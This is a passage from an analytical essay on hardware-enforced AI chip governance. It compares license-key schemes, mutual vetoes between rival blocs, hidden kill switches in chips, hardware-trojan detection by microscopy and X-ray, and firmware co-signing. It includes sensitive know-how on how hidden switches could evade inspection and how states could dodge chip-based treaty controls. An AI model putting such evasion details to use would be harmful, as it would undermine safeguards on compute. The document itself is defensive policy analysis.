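But this arrangement would hardly work as an export control against China. If someone diverted 1,000 American chips to a Chinese company, the Chinese government could license them itself, and could do so secretly. Because a state can't easily prove that it hasn't issued a license, the other key holders might suspect it had even when it hadn't.

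### A key held by the buyer state

The most direct protection against a foreign license issuer is for the buyer state or the chips' owner to hold the key locally. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which each chip needs a license from the government of the country where it is meant to be used.

With this arrangement, the seller state controls no license that it could withhold, so all 100,000 lawful chips keep running in the blockade for as long as the hardware lasts.

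The license still deters theft. If thieves take 1,000 chips from a data center, the buyer's government can refuse to renew the chips' licenses. With 30-day licenses, all the chips would stop within a month. The government could also disable the chips of a private company that diverted them or ran a training job that national law prohibits. Unlike a fine, refusing a license works even if the company has moved the chips abroad.

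Aarne and Petrie warn that a government that licenses each device has much more power over individual users. It could abuse that power by switching off an opposition newspaper's servers as easily as a smuggler's. If the owner holds the key instead, this danger disappears, but the license then protects only against thieves and doesn't restrict the owner.

A locally held key doesn't bind the state that holds it. If the buyer's government helped to divert the 1,000 chips, or is happy to see them reach the prohibited user, it can renew their licenses indefinitely. It can also license chips that its own army uses to break a treaty. The seller state could respond by refusing to sell it more chips. That threat might be strong during a period of rapid progress but weak once the buyer has enough.

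For enforcing export controls, a locally held key is only as reliable as the buyer's government. A seller might accept local keys in Germany or Japan, where it mainly worries about thieves and dishonest resellers, but reject them in a country whose officials it suspects of helping smugglers.

### Mixed rules

Combining a locally held key with foreign ones might reduce some of these weaknesses. In the rules below, the six other states don't include the buyer.

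| Who can license the buyer's chips | What it takes to stop lawful chips | What it takes to license a violator |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer state alone | The buyer refuses | The buyer signs |
| The buyer alone, or any four of six others | The buyer and three of the six refuse | The buyer signs, or four of the six do |
| The buyer plus any one of six others | The buyer refuses, or all six others do | The buyer and one of the six sign |

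Under the rule "the buyer state alone, or any four of six", a foreign coalition can't sabotage the buyer's chips, because the buyer can sign for itself. The six other governments are mainly a backup. If a missile destroyed the buyer's key, four of them could keep the chips in its hospitals running. But the buyer can still license forbidden work. Its government also loses some control over its own companies, because four foreign governments could license a company it was trying to shut down.

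Requiring signatures from "the buyer state plus one other" restrains the buyer more, because it then needs an accomplice to break a treaty. A seller acting alone can't stop the lawful chips, because any of the other five can supply the second signature. The buyer can also stop stolen chips alone by refusing to sign for them.

This rule leaves the buyer exposed if all six other states refuse to sign, as they might if they were all allies of the seller. Giving one of the six keys to a close ally of the buyer would solve that, but the ally could then help the buyer break the treaty. The rule also always requires the buyer's signature, so an attacker who destroyed the buyer's key would stop the whole fleet.

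Another kind of mixed rule depends on what the chips are doing. The buyer could license ordinary work alone but need approval from four of the six other keyholders for a very large training run. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include approval by an authority before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a stricter version, in which the chips for a training run start only after all the parties have cryptographically approved the workload.

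In the blockade, this rule would protect the 40,000 chips that run existing services. The other 60,000 could still do smaller jobs, but the seller's allies could block any very large training run. The rule separates protection from enforcement better than the others do, as long as a treaty needs to restrain only training. It also requires chips that can detect a large run that the owner has disguised as many small ones, which is much harder than counting days or signatures.

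### Who can change the list of keys

A buyer also needs to know whether anyone can change the rule after the sale. In Petrie's 2025 design, the public keys are part of the chip's circuit pattern. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends this over writing the keys into each chip after manufacture, because someone could write the wrong keys by mistake or on purpose.

Keys fixed in the circuit protect a buyer state that holds one, since the seller can't take away its vote. But nobody can reassign the keys. If a chip needs a German license, it would still need one after a German company sold it to a company in Japan. A state that turned hostile would keep its vote for the life of the chip. Giving every buyer state its own key could also be expensive, because the manufacturer would have to change part of the circuit pattern for each country.

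FlexHEG devices would be more adaptable. Petrie and Aarne say a firmware update could change which parties approve later updates and how many votes are needed. If any four of six states can sign such an update, four of them could remove the other two or reduce the number of signatures required to two. A buyer could therefore lose its key after buying the chips.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others. Changing the list of signers could require all six signers to agree. That would protect a minority, but it would also let a state caught helping smugglers veto its own removal.

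Control over signing ordinary firmware matters as much as control over the license keys. Suppose the US and five other states share the license keys, but only Nvidia can sign firmware. The US government could order Nvidia to write an update that makes the chips ignore the other five states' keys. Owners might refuse to install it, but if the chips also required regular updates, they would eventually have to install it or lose the use of their chips. Firmware must therefore require at least the same signatures as the licenses.

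### Stolen keys, destroyed keys and an issuer under attack

Theft and destruction of keys have the same thresholds as collusion and refusal. If a license requires t of n keys, a thief needs t keys to issue one, and an attacker has to destroy n − t + 1 to stop renewals. Under a four-of-six rule, the thief needs four keys and the attacker has to destroy three. If all six keys are required, destroying one is enough.

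A stolen key for signing licenses harms a chip's buyer less than a stolen key for signing disable commands. The thief can keep diverted chips running but can't stop lawful ones, because the rightful holder still has the key and can keep signing licenses. The theft mainly ruins enforcement, since a single issuer whose key leaked would lose control of every chip that accepted it, and no update could revoke a key fixed in the circuit.

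*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends shared signing for this reason, along with hardened devices to store the keys and different keys for different batches of chips. If the 100,000 lawful accelerators were split into 20 equal batches, each with its own key, stealing one key would expose 5,000 of them.

The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against destruction, but each backup is another thing to steal. If each of the six holders in a four-of-six scheme keeps three copies of their key, an attacker has to destroy nine copies to stop renewals. A thief still needs keys from four holders, but can look for each one in three places.

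A state that issues licenses may also be invaded. Foster gives the example of Taiwan, which might not survive a military attack. If Taiwan held the only key and destroyed it to keep it from an invader, every chip that depended on it would stop when its license ran out, including those of countries trying to help Taiwan. If the invader captured the key, it could license its own chips and refuse to license anyone else's.

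Under Foster's rule, the other five countries could still renew licenses without Taiwan, but two refusals would be enough to block them, instead of three. If they lost a second key, any one of the remaining four countries could stop renewals, and if they lost a third, nobody could issue a license.

If the invader captured Taiwan's key instead of destroying it, it would need three more holders to agree before it could license a violator. To stop renewals, it would need two other holders to join it in refusing them.

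A buyer state with a locally held key must also plan for invasion. It could keep a copy in an embassy abroad, but the host government might seize it. Splitting the backup into three pieces, held in the capital, an embassy and a friendly country, would be safer, because any two pieces could restore the key but one alone would be useless to a thief.

### A veto that rivals give each other

So far, a foreign power to refuse has been a danger for the buyer. Two rivals might deliberately give each other that power.

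The idea of splitting control among several parties is older than the current proposals for AI chips. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a hypothetical Alpha Institute that worries about the risks a Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha might agree to give Beta some direct control over Alpha's own use of the technology. The simplest example is a computer that runs a program only after several people enter their passwords. The paper also suggests giving each party a physical part of the system, in case someone breaks the cryptography.

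Sastry and colleagues apply this to AI chips, which would start a training run only after all the parties had signed it. They call the proposal speculative.

In the version that Aarne and Petrie consider simplest, each bloc can disable much of the other's AI computing by refusing to renew its licenses. They don't expect either to do this regularly. The arrangement is meant to give the bloc that is behind in AI some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. They compare this to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, but think it carries less risk of explosions.

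In the table's terms, this arrangement requires both of two key holders to sign every license, so either can stop the chips by refusing. It gives each side the weapon that the other key arrangements try to take away, and relies on the threat of retaliation to keep either side from using it.

The threat works only if carrying it out would hurt both sides about equally fast. Suppose the seller's chips have 180-day licenses, the buyer's have 30-day ones, and both sides renew only at expiry. If both refuse renewals on day 0, the buyer has no licensed chips after a month, while the seller still has five-sixths of its chips. If the licenses were the same length, both sides would lose chips at the same rate, and neither would gain much by refusing first.

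The two sides would also have to limit chips that need no license, because a state with a large stock of them could use its veto and lose little. States that make their own chips could gradually build up such a stock. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that agreements enforced through chips have this weakness.

A dispute about something else could still shut down both countries' computing, including in hospitals and banks. Aarne and Petrie therefore also consider a veto that covers only new kinds of frontier training runs or much larger deployments of existing models. This narrower veto would do less harm but be harder to build. Either veto would be a major concession by the leading state, because it would give a rival a say over its most valuable technology. The leading state might agree if it thought the alternative was an attack on its data centers.

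### When states can't agree on new rules

The rules that a flexHEG device enforces can also expire and stop a fleet of chips, just as licenses can. The states involved therefore need a way to keep the chips running while they argue over the next rules.

Aarne and Petrie start from a group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign any change to the rules. Unanimity makes it hard for one country to use the rules for its own ends. It also lets the state most willing to take risks block every new restriction. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

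Each update would expire after perhaps three months, or one month while the technology was new, and the chip would lock if no new one arrived in time. Any approver could therefore refuse to sign updates until the others gave in to an unrelated demand. Aarne and Petrie are especially worried about a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and its rivals' chips would lock while its own kept working.

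Their solution is to make it easier to extend the old rules than to adopt new ones. All the approvers would still have to sign a change, but one of them, or a majority, could extend the current rules. With six approvers, if any one can extend the rules, all six have to refuse before the chips lock. If four have to sign an extension, three refusals are enough to lock them. A buyer state that is an approver would be safe from this kind of shutdown if one signature is enough for an extension, but not if four are needed.

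But if one approver can extend the old rules alone, it can also cheat. Suppose all six agree to ban a dangerous kind of training. One of them signs the new rules in public, then secretly signs an extension of the old ones for a few of its data centers. The chips there would keep following the old rules because they cannot detect that new ones exist.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes cheating harder, but it also makes it easier to withhold an extension as leverage. With three blocs and a majority rule, for example, two blocs could refuse an extension until the third met their demands. Chips could instead report which version of the rules they were running, but a cheating state might then claim that the chips in question had been lost in transit.

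Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a flexHEG device. The device would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two sets of rules that covered the same period. They leave the details to future research.

They also suggest letting the rules change only to become more permissive. Owners would then want to install each update, so no update would need to expire, and nobody could disable a chip by withholding a new one. But the first rules would have to be strict enough for dangers that nobody had discovered yet, and an owner who had found a flaw in them could decline the update that fixed it.

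## Hidden switches and how a buyer can look for them

All the protections described so far depend on a chip containing only what its maker has declared. A manufacturer could instead build in a hidden switch, an undeclared way to disable the chip through its circuits or firmware, and sabotage a customer without a licensing scheme. The buyer state could then lose its 100,000 accelerators on day 0 even if it held every license key.

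This objection applies to every declared design, and also to chips with no declared controls. But a declared mechanism would make sabotage considerably easier in some cases. Someone who favors licenses could use the objection to argue that licenses add no danger, because a government should only buy chips from a manufacturer it trusts and would then have nothing to fear from a license, but that may not hold in those cases.

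### What a declared mechanism adds

A manufacturer can test a hidden switch on its own chips, but testing it on a customer's fleet would risk discovery, so the manufacturer can't be sure the switch will work in a real data center. A declared mechanism would be used regularly. O'Gara and colleagues see deactivating chips found in forbidden countries as one of its ordinary purposes, so the seller state might have years of practice by the time of a blockade. An expiring license also stops chips at air-gapped sites, where a hidden switch that waits for a signal might never receive it.

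Hiding a switch requires engineers to work in secret and executives to lie to customers, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. Refusing a license, by contrast, is a routine task that the law already assigns to the issuer, and a government would only have to extend it to more chips.

A declared mechanism also makes it easier to deny disabling chips on purpose. If investigators find a hidden switch after it is used, it proves that the maker deceived its customers, but a seller that stops renewing licenses can blame a compliance review or a software fault. Even a deliberate flaw is easier to explain away in a circuit that is meant to stop the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* lists a back door added during design or manufacture as a possible attack, and one of its security goals is that nobody can use the off-switch circuits to block lawful use.

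How much risk a licensing mechanism adds depends on who controls it. Suppose a buyer thinks its chips have a 10% chance of containing a hidden switch, and that a switch would have a 50% chance of working when needed. By that estimate, the seller has a 5% chance of being able to disable the fleet. If the seller also becomes the only issuer of one-day licenses, that chance rises to nearly 100%. If the buyer holds the license key instead, the chance stays near 5%, plus a little for any new flaws in the licensing circuits.

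The percentages are invented, but short licenses from a single foreign issuer would add a lot of risk unless the buyer was already almost certain that its chips contained a working switch. A declared scheme could even reduce the total risk if, as part of the deal, the seller accepted inspections it would otherwise refuse.

### What is known about hidden switches

The best-known story about a hidden switch is unconfirmed. In September 2007, Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear installation in Syria, and a supposedly advanced Syrian radar gave no warning. In *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Adee (2008) reported that bloggers speculated that someone might have temporarily blocked the radar by sending a code to a back door in its commercial microprocessors. Jamming could also explain the failure.

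An anonymous American defense contractor separately claimed in the article that a European chip maker had built a remotely accessible kill switch into its microprocessors. He said French defense companies had used the chips in military equipment so that they could disable it if it fell into hostile hands. The magazine couldn't confirm this either. Later accounts sometimes merged the two claims, which made the radar story sound better sourced than it was. A decade later, *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips* (2018), a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, still called it a rumor.

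The evidence is much better for the ProASIC3, an American military-grade chip that customers program for their own purposes. In 2012 researchers found an undeclared way into it. According to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, an attacker with the right key could reprogram the chip, disable it or permanently damage it. No update could remove this access, because it was part of the silicon.

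Some news reports blamed Chinese manufacturers, but Skorobogatov says his team never did. The chip's maker, Microsemi, confirmed to the team that they had found its factory test interface. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) quotes the company as saying it disables this interface in every chip it ships. The researchers replied that the same key worked on four of the company's product families, that they had extracted it in a day, and that the company hadn't told customers about a fuse they needed to set for better protection.

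Nothing suggests that Microsemi intended this as a weapon, and the attack the researchers described required physical access to the chip. But a buyer who found such an interface would struggle to tell whether it was a leftover testing tool or a deliberate backdoor.

The United States has worried about sabotage in the chips it imports. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that no existing test could detect compromised chips, according to Defense Industry Daily. DARPA's *TRUST* page describes the research program that followed and says the country had no comprehensive way to certify that the chips in its weapons were free of malicious circuits. In January 2008, Adee reports, the program sent three contractors chips with planted malicious circuits to see how many of the circuits they could find.

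No researcher appears to have found a hidden switch in any AI chip, and China offered no technical evidence for its allegation about the H20. This is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders have the means to look for one.

### Open designs and independent tests

Inspectors can't recognize an undeclared circuit unless they know what the chip should contain. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest openly published designs for a chip's security parts, possibly starting from the open-source projects OpenTitan and Caliptra. Commercial designs are less suitable, partly because manufacturers tie their security functions closely to other proprietary systems. Companies also rush new chips to market, which leaves less time for security testing.

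People can still miss a flaw in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival states jointly review a design or create a new one, and justify every choice, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. They expect reviews to work better for firmware and circuit logic than for tamper-proof enclosures, whose security is harder to prove.

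Even if the design of a chip's security processor is published, the design of the accelerator beside it might not be, and any of the accelerator's tens of billions of transistors could be part of a hidden switch. Nvidia is unlikely to publish its accelerator design, because competitors would learn from it. Nvidia could let a buyer's engineers read the files in a guarded room, but they would also learn how to make the chip.

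The buyer can also have the finished product tested. Aarne and Petrie want an organization other than the manufacturer to test every security processor, and they want chips assigned to facilities at random. Observers from each major bloc would watch the factory. Testers would also fuzz a small sample of devices, feeding them large numbers of unexpected inputs to see whether they misbehave.

These tests are good at finding careless mistakes, but they can easily miss a function that someone designed to stay dormant. Testers who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would cover about a sixth of the possible values of a single 64-bit number.

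### Comparing the chip with its design

An image of a chip can show dormant circuits as well as active ones. Inspectors grind and etch the chip to expose its lowest layers, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to compare the images with the design files.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips that Moos designed and had a factory make during his doctoral research. The chips came from four generations of technology, which engineers label in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones.

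The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one group altered the design files. For each chip, it made ten changes to the files at random positions, adding or replacing standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that perform logical operations. A second group looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what had changed or where.

| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
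|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. On that chip, made at 28 nm, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. A person could check the 517 false alarms by eye. The team hoped that a clean room and a microscope designed for photographing chips would improve the results.

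Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analyzed the same images with new software that found all of the original changes. But they also found pairs of cells that do different jobs and can't be told apart with this method: five pairs at 28 nm, one each at 90 nm and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm. An inspector using these images could miss a swap between two such cells.

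Dorschel and colleagues attribute this mostly to the cells themselves, so sharper pictures of the same kind may not help much. More sensitive imaging could distinguish some of the pairs, but would be expensive across a whole chip. They recommend that designers of security-critical chips avoid look-alike cells, and expect that doing so would have little effect on the chip's size or speed. A buyer state could make this a condition of purchase.

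Both studies assume that the designer is honest and that someone alters the chip at the factory or on the way there. A buyer state that fears the seller has to suspect the designer, because Nvidia designs the chips it sells and TSMC only manufactures them. If Nvidia put a switch in the design files, the finished chip would match them and pass the inspection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends auditing the final design as well as photographing a sample of chips.

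### What inspectors can see in newer chips

AI accelerators are harder to inspect than any of these test chips because they are much larger and, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, belong to generations below 7 nm. The main chip in an H100 covers about 800 square millimetres, while the area photographed on the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre. At the speed of that test, one microscope would take more than three years to photograph an H100, even without allowing for its finer details.

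X-rays can show a chip's wiring without destroying the chip. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes a technique in which a tilted chip rotates in a powerful X-ray beam while a detector records how the rays scatter. A computer then works out the wiring in three dimensions. In an early test on a 16 nm chip, the researchers put a small flaw in the design file, and comparing the file with the scanned wiring revealed it immediately.

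The main difficulty is speed. A detailed scan of an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours. At that rate, scanning a chip the size of an H100 would take roughly 3,400 years. Levi and Aeppli hope that better X-ray sources and optics will eventually provide 10,000 times as many X-rays. If scanning time fell in proportion, scanning an H100 would take about four months.

By 2024, a research team using X-rays could distinguish details of 4 nm, fine enough to show individual transistors in a commercial 7 nm chip. But the team had to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgraded X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using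 Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues still considered such methods too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

Nobody appears to have publicly compared a whole AI accelerator with its design, so the detection rate for such chips is unknown. An expert quoted in Courtland (2017) thought X-ray comparison of whole chips would work best on older types with larger features. Designers could therefore make the separate security processor with older technology, which inspectors can check more reliably, though the accelerator beside it would remain hard to inspect.

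### How many chips to inspect

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the chips contain an alteration and the inspection always detects it. Each randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n of them include at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

The table shows how many samples a buyer would need for a 99% chance of finding an altered chip in a fleet of 100,000.

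| Altered chips | Share of the fleet | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 459 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 4,600 |

A seller that wants to cripple a whole country's computing has to alter a large share of the country's chips, and the buyer can detect that by destroying a few dozen to inspect them. If the seller sabotaged only 100 accelerators at one military site, the buyer would probably miss it, because a sample of 44 chips would have only about a 4% chance of including one of them. The buyer can make such targeting harder by deciding at random, after delivery, which chips go to the military. Aarne and Petrie similarly want each customer to receive a random selection of chips, so that nobody can predict where a compromised batch will end up.

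One proposal is to closely examine one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A footnote in the proposal gives this formula but mislabels it as the chance that the sample contains none of the compromised devices, which is actually 37%. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one, inspectors would have to examine about one device in 220.

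Even a 63% chance of being caught might deter a manufacturer, because being caught once could ruin its export business, but it might not deter a government preparing for war.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. If they had only a 70% chance of recognizing each one, independently of the others, and a tenth of the chips were altered, they would need 64 samples instead of 44. If the alteration looked exactly like the approved circuit, altered chips would pass inspection no matter how many were sampled.

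### Updates that arrive after the inspection

Suppose the buyer state photographs the circuits of 44 accelerators in January, reads their firmware and finds nothing wrong. In March Nvidia releases a driver with new firmware that contains a hidden disable command. Secure boot accepts the firmware because Nvidia has signed it. The circuits haven't changed, so the buyer could photograph all 100,000 of its chips without finding the command. If data centers install updates promptly, the command could reach most of the fleet within weeks.

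To prevent this, the chip could reject new firmware unless the buyer state has also signed it. Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme like this for AI chips, but Petrie and Aarne's method for checking several signatures on an update could be adapted for it. The manufacturer would provide the source code, the version of the firmware that people can read. The buyer's engineers would examine the changes and build the firmware themselves to confirm that it matches the file the manufacturer wants to install. Then they would sign it, and the chip would check both signatures before loading it.

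Owners can already reject an update by not installing it, so the second signature mainly protects against updates that someone else would install. For example, a private cloud company might install updates automatically, or an intruder might take over a data center's management network, as happened to Viasat.

Like the safeguards on disable commands, this rule should be built into circuits that no update can change. It does little good in a chip that must install regular updates to keep running. Reviewing firmware also takes skill and time. A slow review delays fixes for security holes, and a country without enough experts would have to sign updates without checking them or hire reviewers from abroad.

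In the blockade, the buyer state would stop approving updates, and all 100,000 lawful chips would keep running on the last version it had accepted until their licenses expired. The rule wouldn't change how long the 1,000 diverted chips ran. But the seller would now need the buyer's agreement to disable a list of diverted chips with new firmware. A buyer that wanted to evade a treaty could also reject an update that fixed a flaw in the license check. It still couldn't install its own firmware, because that would require the manufacturer's signature.

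### Two processors from rival blocs

Rival blocs may not trust any single design, however many inspectors examine it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, with each bloc designing and making one to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device could lock if their outputs differed. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted around the part that compares the outputs, perhaps made of several layers from different blocs. Aarne and Petrie think it would be acceptable if this raised the security overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

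This would work well against secret permission. Suppose the buyer's bloc has hidden a function in its processor that approves a training run forbidden by a treaty. The seller's processor rejects the run, so the outputs differ and the device locks. To secretly approve its own forbidden work, a bloc would also have to compromise the other bloc's processor.

But the arrangement doesn't protect the buyer from a shutdown. If the seller's processors contain a hidden function that makes them give a wrong answer, the outputs also differ and the devices lock. If the seller triggered that function across the fleet on day 0, the buyer state would lose all 100,000 accelerators even though its own processors worked correctly. The diverted chips would stop too if the trigger reached them.

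Aarne and Petrie point out that countries outside both blocs could trust the paired design as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude. This is true of secret permission, but a Gulf state would be more vulnerable to shutdowns than with a single processor, because either bloc could now stop its chips.

License keys involve the same trade-off. Here too, adding a third processor from a neutral state and requiring a majority would prevent either bloc from forcing a shutdown or approving forbidden work alone. The third processor would add further cost, and both blocs would have a strong reason to infiltrate the neutral state's factory.

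Designers could also make the device fall back on baseline rules, such as the limit on cluster size, instead of locking completely. A bloc that wanted to escape a treaty's other rules could then cause a disagreement on purpose, so the baseline would have to be strict enough to make that pointless.

If the two processors disagreed, engineers could give them the same inputs and see which one departed from the specification both are supposed to follow. A seller that cared about future sales might be reluctant to leave such evidence in 100,000 devices. During a blockade, the buyer would still have to get the devices working again, and an enclosure that keeps out smugglers would also make it hard for the buyer's engineers to replace the faulty processor.
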